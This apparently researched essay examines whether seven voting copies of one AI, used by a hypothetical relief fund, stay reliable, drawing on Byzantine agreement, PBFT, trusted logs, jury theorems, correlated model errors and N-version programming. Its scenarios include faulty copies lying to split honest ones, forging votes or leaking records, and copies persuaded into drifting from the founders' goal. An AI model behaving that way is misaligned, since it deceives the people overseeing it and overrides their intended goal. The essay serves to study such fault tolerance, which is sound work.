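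This protocol keeps the honest copies in agreement however many copies are faulty. If five of the fund's seven copies were faulty, the two honest ones would still have identical records of all seven votes after six rounds. But the five faulty copies would have a majority of the votes and could pass any edit they liked. For validity, the honest copies need to be a majority, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives this as the optimal tolerance when copies have signatures and messages arrive on time. Under those conditions, seven copies can tolerate three faulty ones.

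Another reason for the fund to want an honest majority is that the bank isn't one of the copies. A copy knows whether a signed vote reached it before the deadline, but Decentralized Thoughts points out that it can't prove this to an outsider later. If half or more of the copies are faulty, the bank may be unable to tell which group is reporting the true result.

If copies of the same AI sign their messages, each copy needs its own secret key. If the key is in the weights or in a text that all the copies share, any copy can sign as any other. Preferably, the program that runs the model holds the key, so that nobody can talk the model into revealing it. Lamport and colleagues also recommend numbering signed messages, so that a faulty copy can't reuse another copy's signed "accept" from an earlier vote.

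### When messages can be late

So far, the network has been synchronous, meaning that every message arrives within a known time limit. A copy that receives nothing by the deadline can therefore treat the sender as faulty. AI copies might not meet this condition, since one may answer in seconds while another thinks for several minutes, and any site can lose its connection. If the deadline is too short, the protocol will treat honest copies as faulty.

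Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied less predictable networks. In one version, message delivery has a time limit, but nobody knows what it is. In another, everyone knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment, such as the end of an outage. They proved that tolerating *f* Byzantine faults in such networks takes 3*f* + 1 copies, even with signatures.

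Signatures expose a liar only when honest copies compare the messages they received, and a delay can prevent that until after they have decided. Suppose there are six copies, two of them faulty, and an outage separates the four honest ones into two pairs. The faulty copies sign "accept" for one pair and "reject" for the other. Each pair has now heard from four copies, counting itself, and can't wait for the other two because they might be faulty and never reply. So one pair accepts the edit and the other rejects it. When the connection returns, the signatures will prove that two copies lied, but the fund will already have two different goal files. With a seventh copy, each side can wait for five votes. Any two groups of five share at least one honest copy, which won't vote both ways, so the two sides can't reach different decisions.

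Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if messages can take any amount of time and even one copy may stop without warning, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, even if no copy ever lies.

Fischer and colleagues' proof starts by finding a case where the outcome is still open. If all seven copies start with "reject" and their starting votes are switched to "accept" one at a time, the result must change from "reject" to "accept" somewhere along the way, and there it depends on a single copy's vote. If that copy is silent, the others have to decide without it, because it may have stopped. But if it is only slow, its vote may still arrive in time to matter. The outcome therefore depends on the timing of messages as well as the starting votes. They then showed that messages can always arrive in an order that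 keeps both outcomes possible, so the copies may never decide.

This result concerns the worst case, and Fischer and colleagues noted that it doesn't rule out practical solutions. Designers can assume some limit on delays, or let copies make random choices so that they reach a decision with probability 1. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) lists randomized protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults in fewer than a third of the copies and finish in a constant number of rounds on average.

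### Logs that prevent two stories

Another approach is to prevent faulty copies from telling different things to different machines. In *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007), Chun, Maniatis and colleagues gave each machine a small trusted log. The machine can add entries to the log but can't replace them. Each entry has a number, and the log signs a statement of what the entry contains. Other machines ignore any message without such a statement.

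If a faulty copy of the fund's AI enters "accept" as item 12 in its log, it can't show another copy a log in which item 12 is "reject". It can still vote for a bad edit, but it must show every copy the same vote. One version of the system needs only 2*f* + 1 machines, even when nobody knows the limit on message delays. In tests on a file server, it added about 4% to the running time of an ordinary Byzantine fault-tolerant system.

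Another version keeps the usual limit for liveness but protects agreement well beyond it. With seven copies, it would keep making decisions if up to two were faulty. If three or four were faulty, it might stop, but the honest copies would not reach conflicting decisions. Chun and colleagues suggest this version for uses such as banking, where a wrong result is worse than a delay. The same is probably true of changes to a goal.

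Everyone then has to trust the log. If an outsider has broken into one copy, the operator can protect the log by keeping it separate from the software the intruder controls. If the operator might cheat, someone else, such as a hardware manufacturer, has to supply the log.

The main limits are:

| Conditions | Copies needed to tolerate *f* faulty ones | Faulty copies that seven can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
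| Known time limit, no signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 2 |
| Known time limit, signatures | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Unknown time limit, with or without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 2 |
| Unknown time limit, trusted logs | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Unknown time limit, faulty copies can stop but not lie | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| No time limit, deterministic protocol | No number guarantees a decision | 0 |

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

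Most earlier protocols of this kind were too slow to use or relied on messages arriving on time. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, described one fast enough for real services. The protocol, usually called PBFT, keeps several copies of a service consistent by making sure they all carry out the same requests in the same order.

In a group of seven copies, one serves as the primary. It numbers each incoming request and sends it to the others. The copies then send one another a statement of which request they received under that number. When a copy has matching statements from five copies, including itself and the primary, it announces that it is ready. When it has five announcements, it carries out the request and replies. The requester accepts a result once three copies have returned it, because at most two are faulty. If the primary seems to have failed, the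 copies replace it with the next one in line.

Under this protocol, late messages can delay a decision but can't make honest copies disagree. Castro and Liskov guarantee liveness, meaning that the copies eventually reach a decision, only if delays don't grow indefinitely.

They tested the protocol on a file server with four copies. On a set of typical programming tasks, it took 3% longer than the standard file server, which had only one copy but spent more time writing to disk. It took 26% longer than the same server without replication. A request that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 without replication. This delay would hardly matter for an AI that takes several seconds to answer, so the relief fund's main expense would be running seven copies of the AI.

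PBFT requires the copies to be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Language models often aren't, even at temperature zero. The fund could get around this by having one copy write a proposal and the others vote on that exact text. An ordinary program would count the votes and run the protocol, which is probably safer than asking the AI to follow it in conversation.

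The paper also makes an assumption that is harder to meet: "We assume independent node failures." Castro and Liskov say this won't be true under attack unless the operator takes steps, and they suggest running different versions of the program and operating system on each machine, with different passwords and administrators. Seven copies of one AI don't meet that standard, because they all have the same weights. A letter from an applicant that misleads one copy may well mislead the rest, and then all seven could go from working to faulty in a single vote. Castro and Liskov say their method can't hide a software error that occurs in every copy, though it did keep their own system running through a bug that didn't affect all the copies at once.

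PBFT offers no protection once too many copies are faulty. Chun and colleagues give an example with four copies, two of them faulty, in which the two honest copies temporarily lose contact. The faulty copies join one honest copy in approving a request, which makes a quorum of three, then join the other in approving a different request under the same number. For the relief fund, the two requests could be payments that spend the same money.

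The limit applies to copies that are faulty at the same time. Over several decades, the operator would therefore have to repair faulty copies faster than others became faulty. Restarting copies on a schedule to do this is called proactive recovery.

A single faulty copy could leak the applicants' private records, because every copy has to read a request to process it. Castro and Liskov note that their protocol doesn't prevent this. It also doesn't stop an authorized user from submitting false information, which all the honest copies would process in the same way.

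### Agreement on a bad decision

Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to agree on a plan, and they also wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They found the second goal hard to state formally because it would require defining a bad plan, which they didn't attempt. Similarly, they noted that if a faulty sensor sends a meaningless reading, the protocol can only ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless reading.

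"The Byzantine Generals Problem" offers a partial answer. When the generals take a majority vote, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad." That is reasonable if the loyal generals all want to win the battle and can't tell which plan is better, but it is less convincing for a change of goal. If the honest copies split three to two in favor of paying for medical research, two faulty copies can pass the edit by four votes to three. The founders would consider this a bad decision, however close the vote was.

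The protocol can also spread goal drift to copies that had avoided it. Suppose all seven copies are honest, but five have read a persuasive essay and now prefer medical research. Five votes are enough to pass the edit. The other two copies still hold the original goal, but they are honest, so they follow the protocol and install the new file, which leaves no copy working from the founders' text. A quorum of six or seven would have let those two block the change.

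If the essay persuades all seven copies, no quorum helps. All the honest copies start with "accept", so the protocol's validity guarantee requires them to accept the edit rather than keep the founders' goal.

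## Why do identical copies make the same mistake?

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. It carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, the same software error shut down both units, and the backup stopped first.

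The software came from Ariane 4. It converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. Each unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup had stopped in the previous 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer couldn't switch to it. Instead, the main computer treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

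A third identical unit would have shut down too, so triple modular redundancy would not have saved the rocket. Lions blames the shutdown rule on a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". If a component in one unit had burned out, switching to the other would have been the right response. But the hardware in both units was working, and they failed because they ran the same program on nearly the same data.

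The relief fund's seven copies are in a similar position, since they all have the same weights and often read the same documents.

### How much is a correlated vote worth?

The correlation between two copies' errors, written ρ, is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. Score each right vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0, and let σ² be the variance of one vote. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

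σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The average therefore varies as much as the average of only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, apply this formula to teams of language models. As *n* grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 7 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | Upper limit |
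|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the errors of a thousand copies have a correlation of 0.2, the copies count as about five independent ones. Their majority may still be wrong more or less often than a majority of five independent copies, because the correlation alone doesn't determine its error rate.

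Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time on average, and the correlation between copies' errors is 0.2. This could happen if all the copies fail together on 2.2% of questions and otherwise err independently 8% of the time. A majority vote of a thousand copies would then be wrong on 2.2% of questions. But the same average and correlation also arise if each copy errs independently 28% of the time on about 36% of questions and never errs on the rest. The majority would then almost never be wrong, because each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every question.

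### Condorcet's theorem and misleading evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet studied majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form. If voters are independent and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

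Secret ballots don't make voters independent in this sense. Two jurors who never speak can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness. The encyclopedia describes a tension between independence and the theorem's other condition, that voters are right more often than not. If we sort cases finely enough, putting those with the same lying witness together, the votes within each group may well be independent, but in some groups most voters will be wrong.

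Later writers tried to keep Condorcet's conclusion without assuming full independence. Ladha (1992) studied how free speech might keep the correlation between votes low. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, explain that in such models, if the correlation isn't too high, the probability that the majority is right usually still approaches certainty as the jury grows, but more slowly.

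In Dietrich and List's model, all the jurors see the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. Sometimes the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Adding jurors can improve how the jury interprets the evidence, but it doesn't provide new evidence. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

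A simple version of this model works for copies. Suppose that with probability *q* something makes all the copies fail together, and that otherwise each is wrong independently with probability *p*. If *M* is the chance that a majority of independent copies is wrong, the vote is wrong with probability

*q* + (1 − *q*)*M*.

Adding copies reduces *M* but does not change *q*. If *q* is 1% and *p* is 10%, a single copy is wrong 10.9% of the time, seven copies 1.27%, thirteen copies 1.01%, and a thousand copies 1%. After a dozen copies, the operator would do better to spend money on finding the shared causes of failure than on more copies.

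Even a very small *q* matters in a long task. Nine copies with independent errors of 1% have about a 99% chance of getting every one of a million decisions right, but that falls to about 36% if they also all fail together on one decision in a million. Adding more copies cannot raise it above 37%.

### Why samples from one model are correlated

When seven copies answer one question separately, their answers can be independent draws from the same distribution. Across many questions, however, their errors are correlated because some questions are hard for every copy.

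Fortuna and Bertalanič give the formula, which they credit to Boland (1989) and Ladha. If *p*ₖ is a copy's chance of answering question *k* correctly, and *p̄* is the average of those chances, then

ρ = Var(*p*ₖ) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on nine questions out of ten, and 5% of the time on the tenth. Its average accuracy is 86%, and the correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.61. With enough copies, the vote is right on the first nine questions and wrong on the tenth, so accuracy rises to at most 90%. Voting makes the system give the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right.

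Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same model, using 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.93, which made thirty copies equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. Going from two copies to thirty raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Often at least one copy gave the right answer but was outvoted. On grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, while at least one of thirty was right 54% of the time.

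The prompts in this experiment asked for the answer before any explanation, which probably made voting look less effective than it usually is. Two models, gpt-oss-20b and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned first anyway, and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points respectively from using thirty copies instead of one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, which made its answers more random. The correlation between copies fell, but the vote was no more accurate because the copies just gave a wider variety of wrong answers.

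Averaging has the same limit when copies estimate a quantity. On Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all of a model's samples shared on each question. Averaging many samples reduced the error by only about 6%. If the relief fund asks its copies how many households will need help next winter, their estimates could cluster tightly around the wrong number.

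### When self-consistency helps

AI researchers use the term "self-consistency" for voting among samples from one model. The program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the reasoning can vary, and returns the most common answer. MAKER, which solved the million-move puzzle, used a form of this voting on every move.

Self-consistency often helps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.6% with one chain of reasoning to 53.2%. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 80.8% on grade-school mathematics, where the models were usually right, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on competition problems, where they were usually wrong.

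Yang and colleagues use the term "confabulation consensus" for cases in which several agents repeat the same unsupported reasoning and outvote an agent that is correct. The agreed answer can then look more trustworthy than one agent's answer, although nobody has checked the reasoning behind it.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took the model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and checked whether all of them meant the same thing. They tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) on science and trivia questions.

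Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that every sample repeated. If this pattern continues, majority voting will correct fewer errors in larger models, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be the same in every sample.

Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors, scoring each from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the method can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, a method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that repeated. A detector trained on the model's internal activity did better on the repeated errors, scoring 0.79, but that was still below its 0.92 on the errors that varied.

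Many of these repeated errors were specific to one model. Llama 3.1-70B repeated an error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did the same, which suggests using a different model as a check.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

Models that reason at length before answering are more accurate, but Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that their mistakes are less varied, even across separate chains of reasoning. Reasoning models are hard to compare with others because they usually differ in training too. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off using the same weights.

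Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning for both models on all five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on multiple-choice science questions.

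This result might have appeared only because the questions that reasoning still got wrong were the hardest ones. To check, Althoubi compared the two modes on questions that both got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these questions, and reasoning made the wrong answers more alike in all nine.

But reasoning also made errors much rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The greater similarity of the wrong answers roughly cancelled out this benefit for voting. Voting closed about a quarter of the gap between a single sample's accuracy and 100% on the mathematics set, with or without reasoning. This was across all eight models and modes that Althoubi tested, including versions of Olmo 3 and Gemma 3.

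A model that reasons is still the better choice for the relief fund because it will make fewer mistakes. But when several copies are wrong at once, they are more likely to propose the same wrong payment. The voter would then release money it might have held if the wrong answers had differed.

### How can voting make answers worse?

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among 64 of its samples then has only about a 3% chance of being right.

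In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often majority voting is less likely to give the right answer than a single sample. He drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models, without extended reasoning, for every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

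Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. An operator who looked only at the average would miss most of the harm. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's because Llama did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

An operator who uses the vote only when the copies strongly agree can still get many wrong answers. On questions where the most common answer received at least three quarters of the samples, Bahuguna found that this answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence doesn't seem to help either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically still gave its chosen option odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next best. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence,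 in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### Does strong agreement mean the answer is right?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied agreement in larger commercial models, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from gpt-4.1, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. Each run took 50 samples per question, and the questions came from GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest.

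Higher agreement was only weakly associated with higher accuracy. On GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. On the same questions, gpt-4.1-mini's samples reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model's samples agreed more often, but it was no more accurate overall.

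The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so the percentages are rough. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and gpt-4.1 was again more consistent at the same accuracy. An exploratory test of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also found overconfidence in the strongest model.

These results come from difficult questions, and newer models get far more of them right. But a high success rate doesn't make the remaining errors random. Bahuguna describes a test by Zhang and coauthors (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning. About 60% of all errors were on questions where the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the versions, and in most of those cases it gave the same wrong answer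 to every version. A voter comparing answers to these questions would have found little disagreement.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's fixed preference for certain wrong answers is enough to explain such agreement. They estimated those preferences from some runs, used them to simulate independent votes, and compared the simulated votes with other runs. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but less of it in Ding's data from GPT-4.1 models, possibly because the participants used different prompts. So copies can reach a wrong consensus because they have the same preferences, without communicating or conspiring.

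### A wrong goal in every copy

The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose all seven copies have the habit, mentioned earlier, of treating persistence as a sign of hardship, so that applicants who write every week get money ahead of poorer ones who write once. If each copy favors the persistent applicant 90% of the time, the majority does so 99.7% of the time, so voting makes the system follow the flawed goal more consistently.

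If the habit is strong enough, all seven copies vote the same way every time. No quorum or agreement protocol then helps, as with the essay that persuades every copy. Reloading a copy from the stored weights protects against random errors, but it would preserve this flaw because the weights contain it. If someone retrained one copy to judge hardship correctly, the other six would outvote it.

Copies that discuss their answers might notice a mistake if the model can recognize it when asked to look for it. But they would judge any objection with the same weights that produced the mistake. In Dietrich and List's terms, the discussion becomes part of the evidence that all the jurors, here the copies, share.

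It is also less clear what a right answer would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and that whether values can be correct or incorrect is controversial. The founders' intent gives the relief fund a partial standard, but a larger vote only measures better how this model usually reads their text.

A flaw can also stay hidden for a long time. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked well on Ariane 4, and the two guidance units would have agreed on every earlier flight. Similarly, weekly letters might have been a good sign of hardship in the training examples but stop being one when applicants start using AI to write them. After years of agreeing on good payments, all seven copies would begin making bad ones at about the same time.

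Lions found that a ground test with simulated data from Ariane 5's planned flight would have exposed the error. The equivalent for the fund is to test the AI on new kinds of cases and have people who know what the founders wanted judge its answers. The copies' similarity helps here, because a flaw found in one is probably in all of them, and correcting the master file before copying it again fixes them all.

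### What can voting still catch?

Some errors, such as a bit flip, a tampered instruction, or a number misread early in a long task, still affect only one copy. The majority then has the right answer, and the voter can use it.

Voting also removes unlucky samples when the model usually answers a question correctly. Althoubi found that voting on such questions produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

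An operator can sometimes turn a shared error into one that voting can catch. Ding found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from an option's position in the list. If all seven copies see the options in the same order, a preference for the first one pushes them all towards the same answer. Showing each copy a different order spreads those votes over different answers.

The fund could also limit what each copy reads. If one copy reads an applicant's emotional letter and the others see only the household's income and bills, a misleading letter can sway just one vote. But an honest letter may contain the only evidence of an illness or a lost job, and the other six copies would vote without it.

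## Do differently built AIs fail independently?

Seven copies of one AI share every flaw in their weights, so the relief fund's operator might replace them with seven AIs from different companies. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a similar idea for ordinary programs, called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the programs' outputs. The method works only if the teams tend to make different mistakes.

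If the teams' programs fail independently, the formula for random errors applies. Three programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would produce a wrong majority about three times in 100 million runs. Some engineers expected voting to be so reliable that they proposed testing the programs less, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

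Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple missile-defense system. The program reads radar data, checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

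Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their separate failure rates imply only about 126 if failures are independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all 323 as well.

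Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs used rounded numbers, so the results differed in borderline cases. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled the case where the angle at one point is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

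Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They warned that the result came from a single small application and didn't show that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

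### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. The difficulty of an input *x* can be measured by θ(*x*), the share of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on it.

Now pick two of these programmers at random. Neither influences the other, so the chance that both programs fail on input *x* is θ(*x*)². Over all the inputs the system will meet, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

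(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. If the programs failed independently, it would be the square alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The same formula applies to samples from one AI model, so their failures are also correlated when some inputs are harder than others.

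Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average program fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. But on average, two randomly chosen programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as often.

In this example, a majority vote among three programs fails as often as a single program, on 0.5% of all inputs, because the majority is wrong half the time on hard inputs. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on about 0.0075% of all inputs.

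Voting helps more when no input defeats a large share of the programs. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs and no input defeated more than a tenth of the programs. Voting among five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have reduced it more than 100,000-fold. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

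Adding programs makes the vote worse on any input that more than half of them fail on, so there can be a best number of programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it was seven. A low average failure rate doesn't make failures independent, because the dependence comes from how much difficulty varies between inputs.

### Methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from one pool of programmers working in similar ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if teams must use different methods. They treated a method as a sequence of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently.

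Suppose an input has difficulty θ_A for programs written by method A and θ_B for programs written by method B. The chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

(mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but it can be negative. If 1% of inputs defeat half of the programs written by method A, and a different 1% defeat half of those written by method B, then a program written by A and one written by B never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

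Such methods are hard to find. Littlewood and Miller found a way to choose the best mix for certain systems that need only one of several programs to work. For a majority vote among three programs, they found no simple rule whose conditions could be verified in practice.

Testing can also make programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between programs. If every team uses the same tests, for example, the remaining faults are the ones those tests miss. For this reason, Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 tests. AI companies often measure their models on the same public benchmarks, which could have a similar effect.

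Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that an operator can't establish independence by experiment when failures must be extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. Checking this would take tens of billions of runs.

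### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents that write and correct programs. They used 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 random tests. Twenty-seven of those programs then passed a million further tests without a failure.

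Among the other 21 programs, two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, while a much smaller circle, whose diameter joins the two outer points, also contains all three. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models made this mistake, and many failed on exactly the same tests.

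Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times.

Much of this gain came from outvoting the worst program. That program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would be about 173. Almost all the failures that remained after voting came from the shared mistake. Groups that failed at all failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, the number of failures when two of the three members compute the wrong circle.

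Choosing a good model would have worked better than voting here. OpenAI's Codex agent produced 11 programs that passed the screen, and none of them failed in the million tests. But the operator would have needed to know in advance that Codex was a good choice, and 200 tests were too few to show it.

### How much do different models help?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) went beyond a single task like the missile-defense program in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, formed groups from the rest, and measured how much a majority vote improved on a single program. They divided this gain by the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

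Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the expected gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. Varying the model mattered most:

| How the group was formed | Share of expected gain, 3 programs | Share of expected gain, 5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Two or more models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two or more languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
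| Two or more styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

One of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution, but the prompt made little difference. So the relief fund probably can't get much independence by giving seven copies of one AI different instructions.

These shares may make the models look more alike than they are, because the calculation of the expected gain treats every test as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that uneven difficulty alone makes programs fail together. Shared failures still weaken a vote, whatever their cause. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

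Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. An operator who checks only whether AIs fail on the same test cases can therefore miss a flaw they share.

Some pairs of models complemented each other better than others. Groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the expected gain. But no combination beat the best single model. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models then available, so stronger models may complement each other better.

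### Do better models make the same mistakes?

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models fail more independently. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weaker ones shared. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different basic designs.

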